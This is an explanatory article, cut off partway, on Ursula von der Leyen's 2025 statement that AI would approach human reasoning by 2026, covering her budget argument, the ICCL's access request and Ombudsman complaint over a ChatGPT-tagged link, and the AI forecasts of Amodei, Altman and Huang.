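# Ursula von der Leyen's 2025 claim that AI would approach human reasoning by 2026

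## What von der Leyen said and why it was in a budget speech

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told a conference on the European Union's budget that artificial intelligence (AI) would come close to human reasoning in 2026. When the EU negotiated its current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year". The quotations come from her prepared text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). Strupczewski (2025) quoted the same words for Reuters that day in *Next EU budget must be more flexible, have new revenues*.

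In Paris on 11 February 2025, von der Leyen had already said that some people expected AI to approach human reasoning within a year. After her May speech, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for its evidence under the EU's rules on public access to documents. The Commission's answer included statements by three chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, as Combs (2025) reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*. On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later the letter had more than 200 signatories. On 14 November the ICCL disclosed that it had complained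 to the European Ombudsman, which investigates bad administration by EU bodies, about undeclared use of generative AI in the Commission's documents, as L'Indipendente reported in *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). On 16 September 2026 von der Leyen again cited AI chief executives in a major speech, this time because they wanted to slow down.

### The case for a flexible budget

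Von der Leyen has led the European Commission, the EU's executive body, since 2019. The Commission proposes the laws and the budget of the 27-country union, but a long-term budget needs the unanimous agreement of the national governments and the consent of the European Parliament. The EU plans its spending in seven-year periods, under a plan called the Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF). The current MFF runs from 2021 to 2027 and totals 1.2 trillion euros. Strupczewski puts the EU budget at just above 1% of the union's GDP. Farmers and regions together receive two-thirds of the money. The next plan covers 2028 to 2034.

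Von der Leyen's speech was an opening bid in the negotiation over that next plan. The May 2025 conference was part of the run-up to the Commission's proposal, which was published in July at 2 trillion euros. The European Commission's *Annual EU Budget Conference 2025* (2025) invited participants to rethink the future budget and make it "more focused, simpler and impactful", and PubAffairs Bruxelles, in *The Annual EU Budget Conference 2025, ‘From local action to global influence* (2025), announced her keynote on a "policy-based budget". Strupczewski described her remarks as the start of the EU's most acrimonious debate, between countries that pay in more than they receive and net recipients, with farm spending competing against new technology.

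Her speech set out several principles for the next budget: it should be flexible, coherent and simple, and it should have new sources of revenue. AI came up under flexibility. The argument there goes roughly as follows:

1. The EU designed its current budget in 2019 and 2020, for what she called "a world which no longer exists".
2. It committed 90% of the money from the start.
3. The flexible instruments it has worked with since are worth less than 4% of the total. On the 1.2 trillion figure that is under 48 billion euros, spread over seven years, and she called it "far too small and too fragmented".
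4. Nobody can foresee what the EU will need to pay for over such a period.
5. So the next budget must be less rigid. It should keep its long-term investments but be able to adapt to new realities, and in a crisis it should act "like an emergency strike force".

The AI sentences belong to the fourth step, where AI was one of two examples of a general point about uncertainty. Von der Leyen introduced it with "Think about new technologies like AI", and a few lines later she introduced the other example, storms, floods and heatwaves, in the same way. She said that nobody can predict where or when the next disaster will strike, only that climate change will make disasters more frequent.

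The conclusion still follows without the AI example. The disasters support it, and so does the opening of the speech, which arguably has better evidence than either illustration because it covers events that had already happened. Since 2020 the EU had faced the pandemic, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an energy crisis, floods in Italy and an earthquake in Croatia. Von der Leyen recalled long meetings after each emergency at which officials looked for ways to raise money, including using a safety buffer in the budget as an emergency tool. This experience shows fairly directly that a rigid budget causes trouble.

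She later made her case in similar terms. In July 2025, Euronews (2025) reported, she again gave the 90% figure and said it had been "extremely difficult to react fast" to each of the crises of recent years. "Not everything should be decided once for seven years," she added. On 10 November 2025, the day the scientists' letter came out, LaPresse (2025) quoted a letter she had written on the budget. In it, she repeated the line about a world that no longer exists and cited growing demands on the EU and pressure on national budgets.

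AI adds a different sort of uncertainty because the need itself is unclear. Von der Leyen did not say what the EU would have to buy, or stop buying, if AI came close to human reasoning. With a flood, officials know what they will have to pay for and lack only the date and place, so a reserve fund deals with most of the problem. AI is therefore a poor example for an emergency reserve and a better one for the power to redirect long-term investment partway through the seven-year budget.

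She was arguing that forecasts fail, so it is also odd that she illustrated the point with a new forecast, precise to the year. In her next sentence she called it "simply impossible" to know now where innovation will have taken Europe by 2034, when the next budget runs out. Her budget argument requires only that expectations about AI had shifted a great deal since 2020, not that the new expectation was right. If AI fell well short of human reasoning in 2026, that would be one more failed forecast and would not weaken the case for flexibility.

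A defender could argue that the sentence matters little because it was a passing illustration and no spending decision depended on it. But the Commission's President still put on record a dated forecast that she did not need. AI also had a larger role elsewhere in the speech, as the first sector she listed when she described a new European Competitiveness Fund, which is to pool EU investment in strategic industries. Someone who believes that AI will reason almost like a person by 2026 may well want to spend more on it, or spend differently, though von der Leyen did not draw that connection herself.

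### From "some expect" to "we expect"

Three months before the budget conference, von der Leyen had used nearly the same phrase, but with "some" as the subject. She was speaking at the AI Action Summit in Paris to heads of government, researchers, investors and company leaders. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she noted that three new generations of more powerful models had come out in just over a year, and continued: "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." She then moved on to Europe's place in the AI race and to money, including 50 billion euros to top up a private pledge of 150 billion. She used the remark about reasoning to convey the pace of change and did not return to it.

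Between February and May, von der Leyen's deadline became looser but her commitment became firmer. "Within a year's time" in the Paris speech meant by 11 February 2026, while "next year" in the budget speech meant by the end of December 2026. In Paris she said "some expect", which reports other people's opinions and is accurate if some people hold them, even if the prediction fails. In the budget speech she said "we expect", which is a forecast she has to answer for when the date comes.

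The word "some" would also have prompted listeners to ask who these people were, what they knew and whether they gained from being believed. Those questions mattered because the sources turned out to include chief executives, whose claims the scientists' letter, quoted by Combs, describes as "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science". Even if one rejects that judgement, "we" removed the cue to ask. The Commission has its own researchers and advisers, so an audience would naturally assume that its President's expectation rested on their assessment.

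The prediction mattered even more because she made it in a budget speech. An institution turns its expectations into commitments in a long-term budget, and other people plan around them. A chief executive's prediction can move investors, but a finance ministry is under no pressure to treat it as a planning assumption. The ministry has more reason to pay attention when the same prediction comes from the body that drafts the EU's budget.

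Politicians say "we" loosely, so "we thought" in the first half of the statement may only mean that people generally thought so. "We expect" would then mean that people generally now expect it, and von der Leyen would have been describing a shift in opinion rather than making a forecast. But she would still have been making a factual claim about what people, or at least informed people, believed in May 2025, and that claim needs evidence too. The views of three chief executives would be weak evidence for it.

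In her State of the Union address of September 2026, she explained how she got from the companies' view to her own. She told the European Parliament that the "CEOs of the most advanced companies" wanted to slow work on "self-recursive models", by which she seems to have meant AI systems that help to improve AI, according to Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions*. She concluded that if the developers are clear, "then we should be too". Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*, gives slightly different wording from Euronews' live coverage, and points out that her phrase "pace the frontier" came from an essay Amodei had published four days earlier. She relied on the companies at least as heavily as in 2025, but listeners could tell whose opinion it was and judge her inference.

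### What the sentence commits her to

Much of the later dispute came from people interpreting the same words differently and so testing different claims.

The "we" in von der Leyen's statement could refer to the Commission, to everyone who took part in the budget negotiations, or to informed opinion in general. If she meant the Commission, there should be internal papers or advice from around 2020 that give a date near 2050, and newer ones that give 2026. If she meant informed opinion, the evidence would be in surveys of researchers and published forecasts. The Commission's spokesperson later referred to forecasts made "five or ten years ago", which suggests that the older date came from outside predictions. The spokesperson also used "we" for the Commission's own position.

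Von der Leyen gave no probability when she said "expect." The word could mean 55% or 95% confidence, and a budget planner would treat those two cases very differently.

Von der Leyen did not say how close AI would have to come to human reasoning to "approach" it. She cannot have meant only that AI was getting better, because that was already true in 2019, and neither 2050 nor 2026 would then make sense as a date. She spoke of something that would "happen", so she must have had in mind some degree of closeness that AI had not yet achieved in May 2025. Approaching human reasoning is still a weaker claim than reaching it, and some outlets missed the difference. MLex, for instance, summarised her as claiming that AI "would reach human-level reasoning by next year".

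"Human reasoning" is vaguer still. It could mean the reasoning of an average adult, a trained professional or the best mathematician alive. It includes proving a theorem, working out why a project is late and noticing that one has misunderstood the question, and a system may be excellent at the first but unreliable at the others. The phrase had also taken on a technical connotation by 2025, because AI companies were selling "reasoning models", which are trained to work through a problem in steps before they answer. The companies advertised these models largely with scores on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

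Von der Leyen did not use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Nor did she mention superintelligence, which Combs explains as a hypothetical ability to reason better than humans. Kris Shrishak, a fellow at the ICCL who signed the letter, and Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, nevertheless wrote in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that she had "echoed the claims and speculation of tech CEOs" about both. This overstates what she said, especially about superintelligence, since AI that approaches human reasoning has not yet passed it. The link to AGI is better supported, because the same article quotes the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expected the next generation of models to bring a leap in capabilities "towards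 Artificial General Intelligence".

The only precise part of the statement is "next year". It means calendar year 2026, which began just over seven months after the speech and ends just over nineteen months after it.

With so much open, the sentence supports at least three readings:

- On the human-level reading, AI would come close to people across reasoning in general by the end of 2026.
- On the test-performance reading, AI would by then match skilled people on reasoning tests and well-defined problems, whatever it could or couldn't do elsewhere.
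- On the faster-progress reading, AI is advancing faster than older forecasts said, and the statement means no more than that.

The human-level reading is the closest to ordinary English. "Human reasoning" without a qualifier suggests all human reasoning, and most of an audience at a budget conference would presumably have understood it that way. It is also the most demanding reading, because it includes the open-ended kinds of reasoning that are hardest to measure. People could still disagree about whether the claim was right even after seeing the 2026 systems.

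Nobody at the Commission said at the time that the claim was about performance on tests. This reading is appealing because it makes the claim checkable, as tests have scores and skilled people can take them too. It also fits how AI companies were using the word "reasoning" in 2025. But von der Leyen did not hint that she meant only tests, and a listener who did not follow AI would have had no reason to assume so.

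The faster-progress reading comes from the Commission itself, after the scientists' letter. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson told the Irish broadcaster that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year. "We are saying that progress is moving ..." the spokesperson said, adding that planning must stay flexible. This reading fits the budget argument very well, since that argument required only a large shift in expectations, but it fits von der Leyen's words badly. She named an event and the year in which she expected it, and the reading leaves out the year. The spokesperson's explanation would have applied equally well if she had said 2030 or 2035.

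## How the Commission came to name its sources

In the budget speech, von der Leyen gave no source for her forecast. The Commission named sources only after the ICCL asked for them under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU law on public access to documents. The law gives EU citizens, and anyone who lives or has a registered office in the EU, a right to see documents that the Commission, the Parliament and the Council hold. Applicants do not have to give a reason.

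The right covers only documents that already exist, so officials do not have to write a new one to answer a question such as "what is your evidence?" The ICCL could ask for a briefing note on AI forecasts if a speechwriter had kept one, but there might be nothing to hand over if the forecast came from general knowledge.

### How a request works

On 10 November 2025, another applicant, Le Borgne, asked the Commission for its staff guidelines on generative AI. His published correspondence with the Commission, *I would like access to Guidelines for staff*, shows the procedure step by step.

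1. The Commission registers the request and gives it a case number. Someone who applies by email must also supply a postal address, and the clock does not start until they do.
2. The Commission then has 15 working days to answer. Le Borgne's deadline was 1 December.
3. It can give itself another 15 working days. It did so here because several departments held the documents and it had to consult them, which moved the deadline to 22 December.
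4. If the Commission refuses all or part of the request, or misses the deadline, the applicant can ask it to reconsider. This is called a confirmatory application, and the same time limits apply again.
5. If that fails too, the applicant can complain to the European Ombudsman, whose findings are not binding, or sue in the EU's General Court, which can annul the refusal.

Le Borgne did not need the last two steps, because the Commission answered on 15 December, five weeks after he wrote. It responded with ten documents and a list of how much of each it was disclosing.

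Other applicants have had to go further. The Commission refused to process one person's requests at either stage because it considered them an abuse of the right of access, citing a statement on the applicant's website, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to process requests for public access*. In 2026 another applicant requested the text messages that von der Leyen had exchanged with other leaders in a "Washington Group" chat. The Commission issued its initial decision on 5 March, and the applicant complained to the Ombudsman, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission dealt with a request for public access*. The General Court has also criticised von der Leyen for refusing to disclose her messages with the head of Pfizer, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as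 EU complaints surge* (2026). The same article quotes a call for improvement in the "timely and consistent handling of access requests".

### What the ICCL asked for and what it received

The ICCL asked what data the statement about human reasoning was based on and, according to L'Indipendente, waited about three months for an answer. The scientists wrote in their letter that the disclosure "followed a lengthy process to obtain this information"; peberanek reposted the passage in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025).

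Neither gives the date of the request, but one can narrow it down. The ICCL posted the Commission's reply on its website in an October 2025 folder, under a file name that gives Kris Shrishak as the addressee. If the reply came by the end of October and took three months, the request was made between 20 May, the day of the speech, and about the end of July.

The law allows six weeks for a first answer, counting fifteen working days and a full extension, and three months is about twice that. Either the Commission's first answer was around six weeks late, or the ICCL got nothing useful at first and had to ask for a review, which can take another six weeks. "Lengthy process" fits a review a little better, though it could also describe one very late letter. A slow start, for instance because the Commission wanted the request clarified, could also account for some of the time.

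The public knows what the reply contained only through the ICCL, the scientists' letter and press reports. According to L'Indipendente, the Commission based its estimate on two general grounds, an analysis of the scientific literature and what the article renders in Italian as "professional knowledge of the Commission's services". L'Indipendente takes the second phrase to describe outside experts. In EU jargon, however, "services" are the Commission's own departments, so the Commission more probably meant that its officials know the field. That may be true, but undocumented knowledge is very hard to check. L'Indipendente mentions no internal forecast or briefing note among the material.

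The Commission also named the three chief executives and Yoshua Bengio, a Université de Montréal professor and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Combs adds that the Commission supplied quotes as well as sources.

In their letter, the scientists say that von der Leyen relied on the three executives, but they leave out Bengio. The omission matters because their complaint about financial motives applies much less obviously to a university professor. It would have been fairer to say, as L'Indipendente does, that three of her four named sources ran companies that profit from high expectations of AI. The criticism would still hold in that form, because one academic is not a review of the literature and an executive's public remarks are not scientific literature in any ordinary sense.

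The reply contained four links. Neither L'Indipendente nor Combs assigns one to each person, and neither gives the title, author or date of any of the four pages. The missing dates matter most, because a page from June 2025 could not have informed a speech in May. If even one page was dated after the speech, that would prove that somebody had looked for sources afterwards.

### The ChatGPT tag

At least one of the links ended with the tag `utm_source=chatgpt.com`. Website owners use tags like this to track where their visitors come from, such as a newsletter, an advertisement or another site. The tags normally don't change the page that opens. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, adds this one to links in its answers.

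By far the most likely explanation is that someone at the Commission asked ChatGPT a question, got the link in the answer and copied it with the tag still attached. There is no obvious reason to type the tag by hand, though anyone could. The person who used ChatGPT may not have been the person who wrote the reply, since a link keeps its tag when people paste it into a note or forward it.

The tag is no evidence about who wrote the speech or what that person had read. It has no date, so it doesn't show whether the search took place before or after 20 May. It also doesn't make the page unreliable, since an interview with Altman is the same whether a reader finds it through ChatGPT or an ordinary search engine. An official could have copied the link and still written every sentence of the reply.

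Some of the coverage went further than this. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reported the ICCL's claim that ChatGPT had "generated" at least one link, which could suggest an invented reference. Chatbots do sometimes invent references, but a reader can rule that out by opening the link. A few days later, the story had passed from Euractiv through the agency Prensa Latina to the Lao news agency, KPL. KPL's *EC accused of using AI in responses* (2025) reported an accusation that one tag cannot support, that the Commission used ChatGPT "to generate official responses".

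### Were these the speechwriters' sources?

The ICCL asked what the statement was based on, and the Commission answered with names and links. The speechwriters may have used those pages in May, or officials may have compiled the list months later to answer the request. The public evidence does not show which happened, so what follows is inference.

Several things suggest that the Commission compiled its list of sources afterwards. People tend to ask a chatbot for sources when they already have a claim and need a reference. The general grounds are vague, as one would expect if nobody had kept a file. A file would have been the natural thing to disclose, since the law covers existing documents.

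On the other hand, whoever drafted the "some expect" line for the Paris speech must have had somebody in mind, and heads of AI companies are the obvious candidates. A speechwriter in a hurry could also have used ChatGPT in the spring and saved the link. The long wait proves little either way, since in Le Borgne's case the Commission needed an extension even to collect guidelines it already had.

It seems most likely that the drafters knew roughly what the company heads were predicting and wrote the line from memory, and that someone searched for pages to cite when the request arrived. "Professional knowledge" would then be a fairly honest description of where the sentence came from, and the links would illustrate that knowledge without being its source.

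If the speechwriters worked from the four pages, the scientists were right that von der Leyen "relied on" the executives, and the mistake was the choice of sources. If officials found the pages later, nobody outside the Commission knows what she relied on. That is arguably worse for the Commission, because its President would have put a date on human-like AI without any recorded basis, and it would then have presented pages found afterwards as her basis. The scientists could hardly be blamed for believing what the Commission told them.

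If any of the four pages dates from after the speech, officials added at least that source later, but four earlier pages would fit either account. Drafts of the speech, or emails between the people who wrote it, would be much better evidence, and a new access request could ask for them.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

The ICCL complained to the Ombudsman about the Commission's reply to an access request because the Commission had used generative AI in a public document without saying so. Complaints that follow access requests are usually about a refusal or a delay. KPL dates the complaint to Monday 17 November 2025, but L'Indipendente reported on 14 November that the ICCL had already sent it.

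The ICCL argued that EU institutions have a duty to give accurate information, and that chatbots are built to be convincing, not necessarily reliable. An institution that relies on them may therefore fall short of its duty of good administration. Shrishak wanted institutions to disclose every use of such tools and give details of the tool, "even if the output from such tools has been assessed by their staff". The ICCL also accused the Commission of breaking its own rules.

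Those rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines for Staff on the Use of Online Available Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The European Commission adopted them in April 2023, as it later told the Ombudsman. They apply to all staff and to contractors, but only for tools that other companies offer to the public online, such as ChatGPT. The Commission assesses its in-house tools separately, case by case. There are five rules:

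- Staff must not give a chatbot personal data or information that is not already public.
- They should check its answers for bias and factual errors.
- They should check whether its output infringes anyone's copyright.
- They must "never directly replicate the output of a generative AI model in public documents".
- They should not depend on such tools for critical and urgent work.

The fourth rule, read literally, covers the link, because the address was part of ChatGPT's output and someone reproduced it down to the tag. But the rule gives the creation of Commission texts as its example, and it comes at the end of a passage about chatbots reproducing copyrighted material without credit, a problem that a link to somebody else's page hardly raises. If staff copied only the tagged link, this was at most a minor breach. It would be a serious one if they had also copied the explanation around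 it, but the tag doesn't show whether they did.

The second rule is more relevant to what went wrong, if anything did. It requires staff to check ChatGPT's output, which here would have meant opening the page and judging whether it was good evidence for a forecast by the Commission's President. None of the five rules requires staff to disclose that they used AI. Shrishak's demand for disclosure was a proposal for a better rule, and the Commission could have ignored it without breaking the 2023 text.

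The 2023 text may also have been out of date by then. A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the latest guidelines dated from May 2025, while Le Borgne's request refers to a July 2025 revision. Either revision could have changed the rule on copying before officials replied to the ICCL.

In its 2023 guidelines, the Commission also explained to staff how chatbots work, and told them that a fluent answer "could give the impression that the model has human-like reasoning capacity". Two years later, its President expected AI to approach human reasoning by 2026.

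The Commission's defence was that it uses AI responsibly. "We have our own GPT tool," the spokesperson said, and "there is always human oversight". The tool is called GPT@EC, and Shrishak and Birhane report that the Commission told one of them it would cost about 7 million euros over three years. But an in-house tool does not explain the tag, which is the one that the public ChatGPT service attaches to its links. The distinction matters because the 2023 rules cover the public service but not the in-house tool. According to KPL, the Commission declined to clarify whether it had used such tools in this case, saying that its rules are internal. A person may well have read and approved the page, but nobody removed the tag.

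The last report on the complaint came on 21 November 2025, when KPL, citing Euractiv, wrote that the Ombudsman was considering whether to open a formal inquiry. An inquiry was not especially likely. The office handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before, and counted 492 inquiries, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). That is about one inquiry for every seven complaints, although many complaints fall outside the office's remit and this one probably did not. In *Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability in Commission's use of AI*, the European Ombudsman had already advised the Commission on how to stay accountable when it uses AI in its decisions.

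## What Amodei, Altman and Huang had forecast

Of the three chief executives the Commission named, only Dario Amodei had given 2026 in his best-known statements. He thought AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner could arrive that year, or much later. Sam Altman had said OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but he had not said when it would. Jensen Huang had guessed AI would do well on any human test by about 2029.

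It isn't confirmed that the links in the Commission's reply led to any of these statements. But these were the three men's most prominent statements about timing before 20 May 2025, so they are the most likely basis for a line that someone wrote from memory.

### Amodei: as early as 2026

Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about the good that AI might do. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", which he said "could come as early as 2026" but could also take "much longer".

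His definition of powerful AI is demanding:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It can do whatever a person can do remotely with a computer, including directing experiments and ordering materials, and does it better than the most capable humans.
- It works on its own for hours, days or weeks at a time, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
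- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei's forecast went far beyond von der Leyen's claim. A system that reasoned about as well as a competent graduate, but made some odd mistakes and needed supervision, would arguably "approach human reasoning" while failing nearly every item on Amodei's list. This helps her case somewhat, because AI would presumably come close to human reasoning before it surpassed Nobel Prize winners. Anyone who thought AI could surpass them in 2026 should have thought it at least as likely to approach human reasoning by then.

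But the essay mentions 2026 only in an aside and doesn't argue for it. Amodei says the timing of powerful AI is a huge topic that he could write a separate essay about, and he puts it aside. He then assumes that powerful AI will come "reasonably soon" and discusses the five to ten years after it does.

In January 2025 Amodei went further, writing in an essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek and US export controls that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". Lockwood, who keeps notes on such predictions, treats the essay as a repeat of his earlier timeframe, but the wording is stronger, because "most likely" expresses an expectation and "as early as" only a possibility. Of everything the three men had said, the essay best supports von der Leyen's date.

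A month later Amodei sounded more cautious. In a statement published by Anthropic, he criticised the Paris AI summit and said the country of geniuses would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls the AI Action Summit a ‘missed opportunity’*, a reposted news story, dates the statement to the Tuesday of the summit. That was 11 February, the day von der Leyen gave her "some expect" speech there. Her speechwriters are unlikely to have taken the line from a statement issued that day, but they could have taken it from either of his essays. By May, all three texts were available to them.

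None of these texts gives a probability for 2026 alone. If, for example, Amodei had put 60% on 2026 and 2027 together, divided evenly, he would have given powerful AI a 30% chance of appearing in 2026. His figure for AI that merely approached human reasoning would have been higher, perhaps much higher, but he didn't give one.

Journalists had already begun to drop his qualifications. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* still included in its headline that it could take much longer. But after the Paris statement, Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns*, another reposted story, had a headline stating that AI "will match" a country of geniuses "by 2026". Its first paragraph gave a looser date, "within two years", and the next sentence gave 2026 or 2027. Someone who read only the headline would have seen a claim close to the one von der Leyen made in May.

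### Altman: the method but no date

Altman's best-known statement comes from a January 2025 blog post called *Reflections*: "We are now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally ...". *Time* quoted the sentence and gave OpenAI's traditional definition of AGI, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Its example was a system that could manage a complex coding project from start to finish.

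The post gives no date for AGI. The closest it comes is a forecast that the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, only "may" "join the workforce" in 2025 and noticeably change how much companies produce. A company can know how to build something and still need years to raise the money, obtain the chips and build the data centres. It can also be wrong about knowing how. Altman had made much the same claim to know how to build AGI a couple of months earlier, when he told the investor Garry Tan that "we basically know what to go do" and that part of it was "using current models in creative ways", as Lockwood records.

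He had been slightly more specific about superintelligence. In a September 2024 essay he wrote that it might be "a few thousand days" away, or longer. If he meant two or three thousand, he was describing a period between early 2030 and late 2032. OpenAI had said in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years, which points to roughly the same period. AGI would come before superintelligence on any ordinary understanding of the terms, but these dates are as consistent with AGI in 2029 as in 2026.

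Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks after *Reflections*, Altman told AI fans to cut their expectations "100x" after some had taken teasers from OpenAI employees as a sign that the company had already achieved AGI. This doesn't contradict the blog post, since he had never claimed to have built AGI, but it means that four months before the budget speech, one of the Commission's named sources was publicly asking people to expect less of his company in the near term.

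### Huang: five years to pass the tests

Huang's forecast is the oldest of the three and the most carefully limited. At an economic forum at Stanford University in March 2024, someone asked him how long it would take to create computers that think like humans. He replied that the answer depended on the definition. If the goal was to pass human tests, he guessed that AI would do well within five years on any test people could list. At the time, AI could pass bar exams but struggled with exams in medical specialties such as gastroenterology.

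Huang said AGI might be much further away under other definitions. Scientists still disagree about how human minds work, and engineers find it hard to build something without a defined goal.

Those five years run to March 2029. He said "within" five years, so success in 2026 would have been consistent with his forecast, but he gave no reason to expect it so early. His forecast also fits von der Leyen's claim only if she meant test performance. If she meant human-level AI, his view counts more against her claim than for it, because he thought that broader goal could be much further off and wasn't yet well defined.

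### Where the three disagree

| Statement | What he forecast | How he defined it | Date | Hedges | Reasons given | Does it support "already next year"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, autonomous, in millions of copies | As early as 2026 | Could take much longer | None for the date | As a possibility |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI that outdoes almost all people | Smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026–2027 | "Most likely" | Continued growth in computing power and spending | Partly, as one of two likely years |
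| Anthropic, February 2025 | A "country of geniuses" | Like a new state full of highly intelligent people | 2026 or 2027, and by 2030 at the latest | "Possibly", then "almost certainly" | The pace of progress | As a possibility |
| Altman, January 2025 | Ability to build AGI | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | None for AGI; first agents in 2025 | "May", for the agents | Confidence in OpenAI's methods | No |
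| Huang, March 2024 | AI that passes human tests | Does well on any test people can list | Within five years | A guess; other definitions may take much longer | Progress on exams | No, though 2026 is not ruled out |

Amodei's forecast was about a workforce of superhuman researchers, Altman's about paid work, and Huang's about exams. A system could ace every exam and still be unable to run a project for a week. None of the three forecasts was quite about "human reasoning", although they all overlap with it.

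The forecasts also differ in kind. Amodei's 2026 was the earliest year he thought possible, at least in his October essay, while Huang's 2029 was the latest he expected. Altman gave no year. Von der Leyen's "We expect this to happen already next year" reads like a central estimate, the year in which she thought it would probably happen. Getting a central estimate of 2026 from the three men's statements requires relying almost entirely on Amodei, particularly his January 2025 essay.

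The choice of executives also mattered, because other heads of AI developers had given later dates. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had predicted that AGI would "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035, and the chief executive of the Chinese company Baidu had put it more than ten years away, according to Lockwood. If the Commission wanted to know what such executives thought, it had reason to report a range that began in 2026 and ran well into the 2030s.

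Still, the three executives it did name support part of von der Leyen's claim. Amodei and Huang both expected very large advances by about 2030, well before 2050, and nothing Altman wrote suggests that he disagreed. Von der Leyen could have said that several leading AI developers now expect such advances within about five years, and that one of them thinks they could come as soon as 2026. That would have been accurate and would have supported her budget argument just as well.

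### What they stood to gain

All three men led companies that benefit when investors, customers and governments believe that very capable AI is close.

Anthropic needed a great deal of outside money to train its models. In March 2025 it announced raising $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Investors at that price were paying mostly for what they thought the company would become, so a forecast of powerful AI within two years was also, in effect, a statement about the value of its shares. Amodei himself wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI companies praising their technology "can come off like propagandists", and that spending too much time "talking your book", meaning promoting one's own investments, is bad for the soul.

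Amodei also had a political interest in an early date. His January 2025 essay argued for restricting China's access to advanced chips, and in the Paris statement Anthropic called for more attention to the AI supply chain. Both demands sound more urgent if powerful AI is two years away than if it is twenty. A year later, though, he wrote that he would oppose selling the chips to China even if powerful AI were much further off.

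Altman's stake was less direct. He has said that he holds no direct equity in OpenAI, but he was raising even more money. At the end of March 2025, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to 40 billion dollars at a valuation of 300 billion. AGI also mattered to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest backer. Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when AGI had arrived. Altman's confident talk about AGI therefore concerned a term in his company's most important commercial relationship, although claiming to know how to build AGI did not affect the licence.

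Huang sold the chips that the others needed. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in about 130 billion dollars, nearly nine-tenths of it from its data-centre business. He also owned roughly 3.5% of the company. Shrishak and Birhane describe him as a chief executive "with a vested interest in promoting AI hype", in a passage about a German minister who had cited him. They are right about the interest, but Huang gave the latest date and the narrowest definition of the three, even though he probably had the largest personal fortune at stake. Nvidia's sales depend on customers believing that more computing power will remain worth buying, and they can believe that without expecting human-level AI in any particular year. Export controls also cost Nvidia business in China, so Huang's interest on that question conflicted with Amodei's.

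These interests are a reason to look for evidence behind each forecast. The published statements contain little of it.

### What they could see that others couldn't

The best argument for listening to the executives anyway is that they knew things outsiders didn't. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it was testing o3, its next reasoning model, as Fortune noted. When Altman published *Reflections* in January, he could already use o3, which the public could not, and he had presumably seen early results from its successor. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model trained to reason at length, 13 days after Amodei's Paris statement, so he almost certainly knew how well it worked when he spoke.

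Huang had a different kind of inside knowledge, because Nvidia learns early how many chips its customers want and when it can deliver them. That information is a good guide to how much computing power developers will have in two years, but a much weaker guide to what their models will be able to do with it.

A company with an unreleased model knows what it can do a few months before anyone else. That knowledge is valuable for a forecast about the next year, but less so for one about the next five. The advantage also ends once the model is released. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so the Commission's own staff could test it by the time von der Leyen spoke in May. The Commission could learn from the public statements only that the executives were confident. If private results were the real reason for the early dates, it would have had to ask the companies for them, or wait for the release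 and judge the models itself.

Some of the evidence that shaped Amodei's view was public. He and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and more training. Anyone can extend such a trend, but it is harder to establish that a particular level of measured skill amounts to powerful AI, and working at Anthropic helps less with that.

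### How the dates have moved since

Amodei finally gave his reasons in January 2026. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the definition of powerful AI word for word and says that it "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further. Fortune (2026) dates the essay to a Monday, which was 26 January. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. For about a decade AI systems have improved smoothly at nearly every mental skill that researchers can measure.
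2. Three years earlier they had struggled with elementary school arithmetic. Now they were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to AI.
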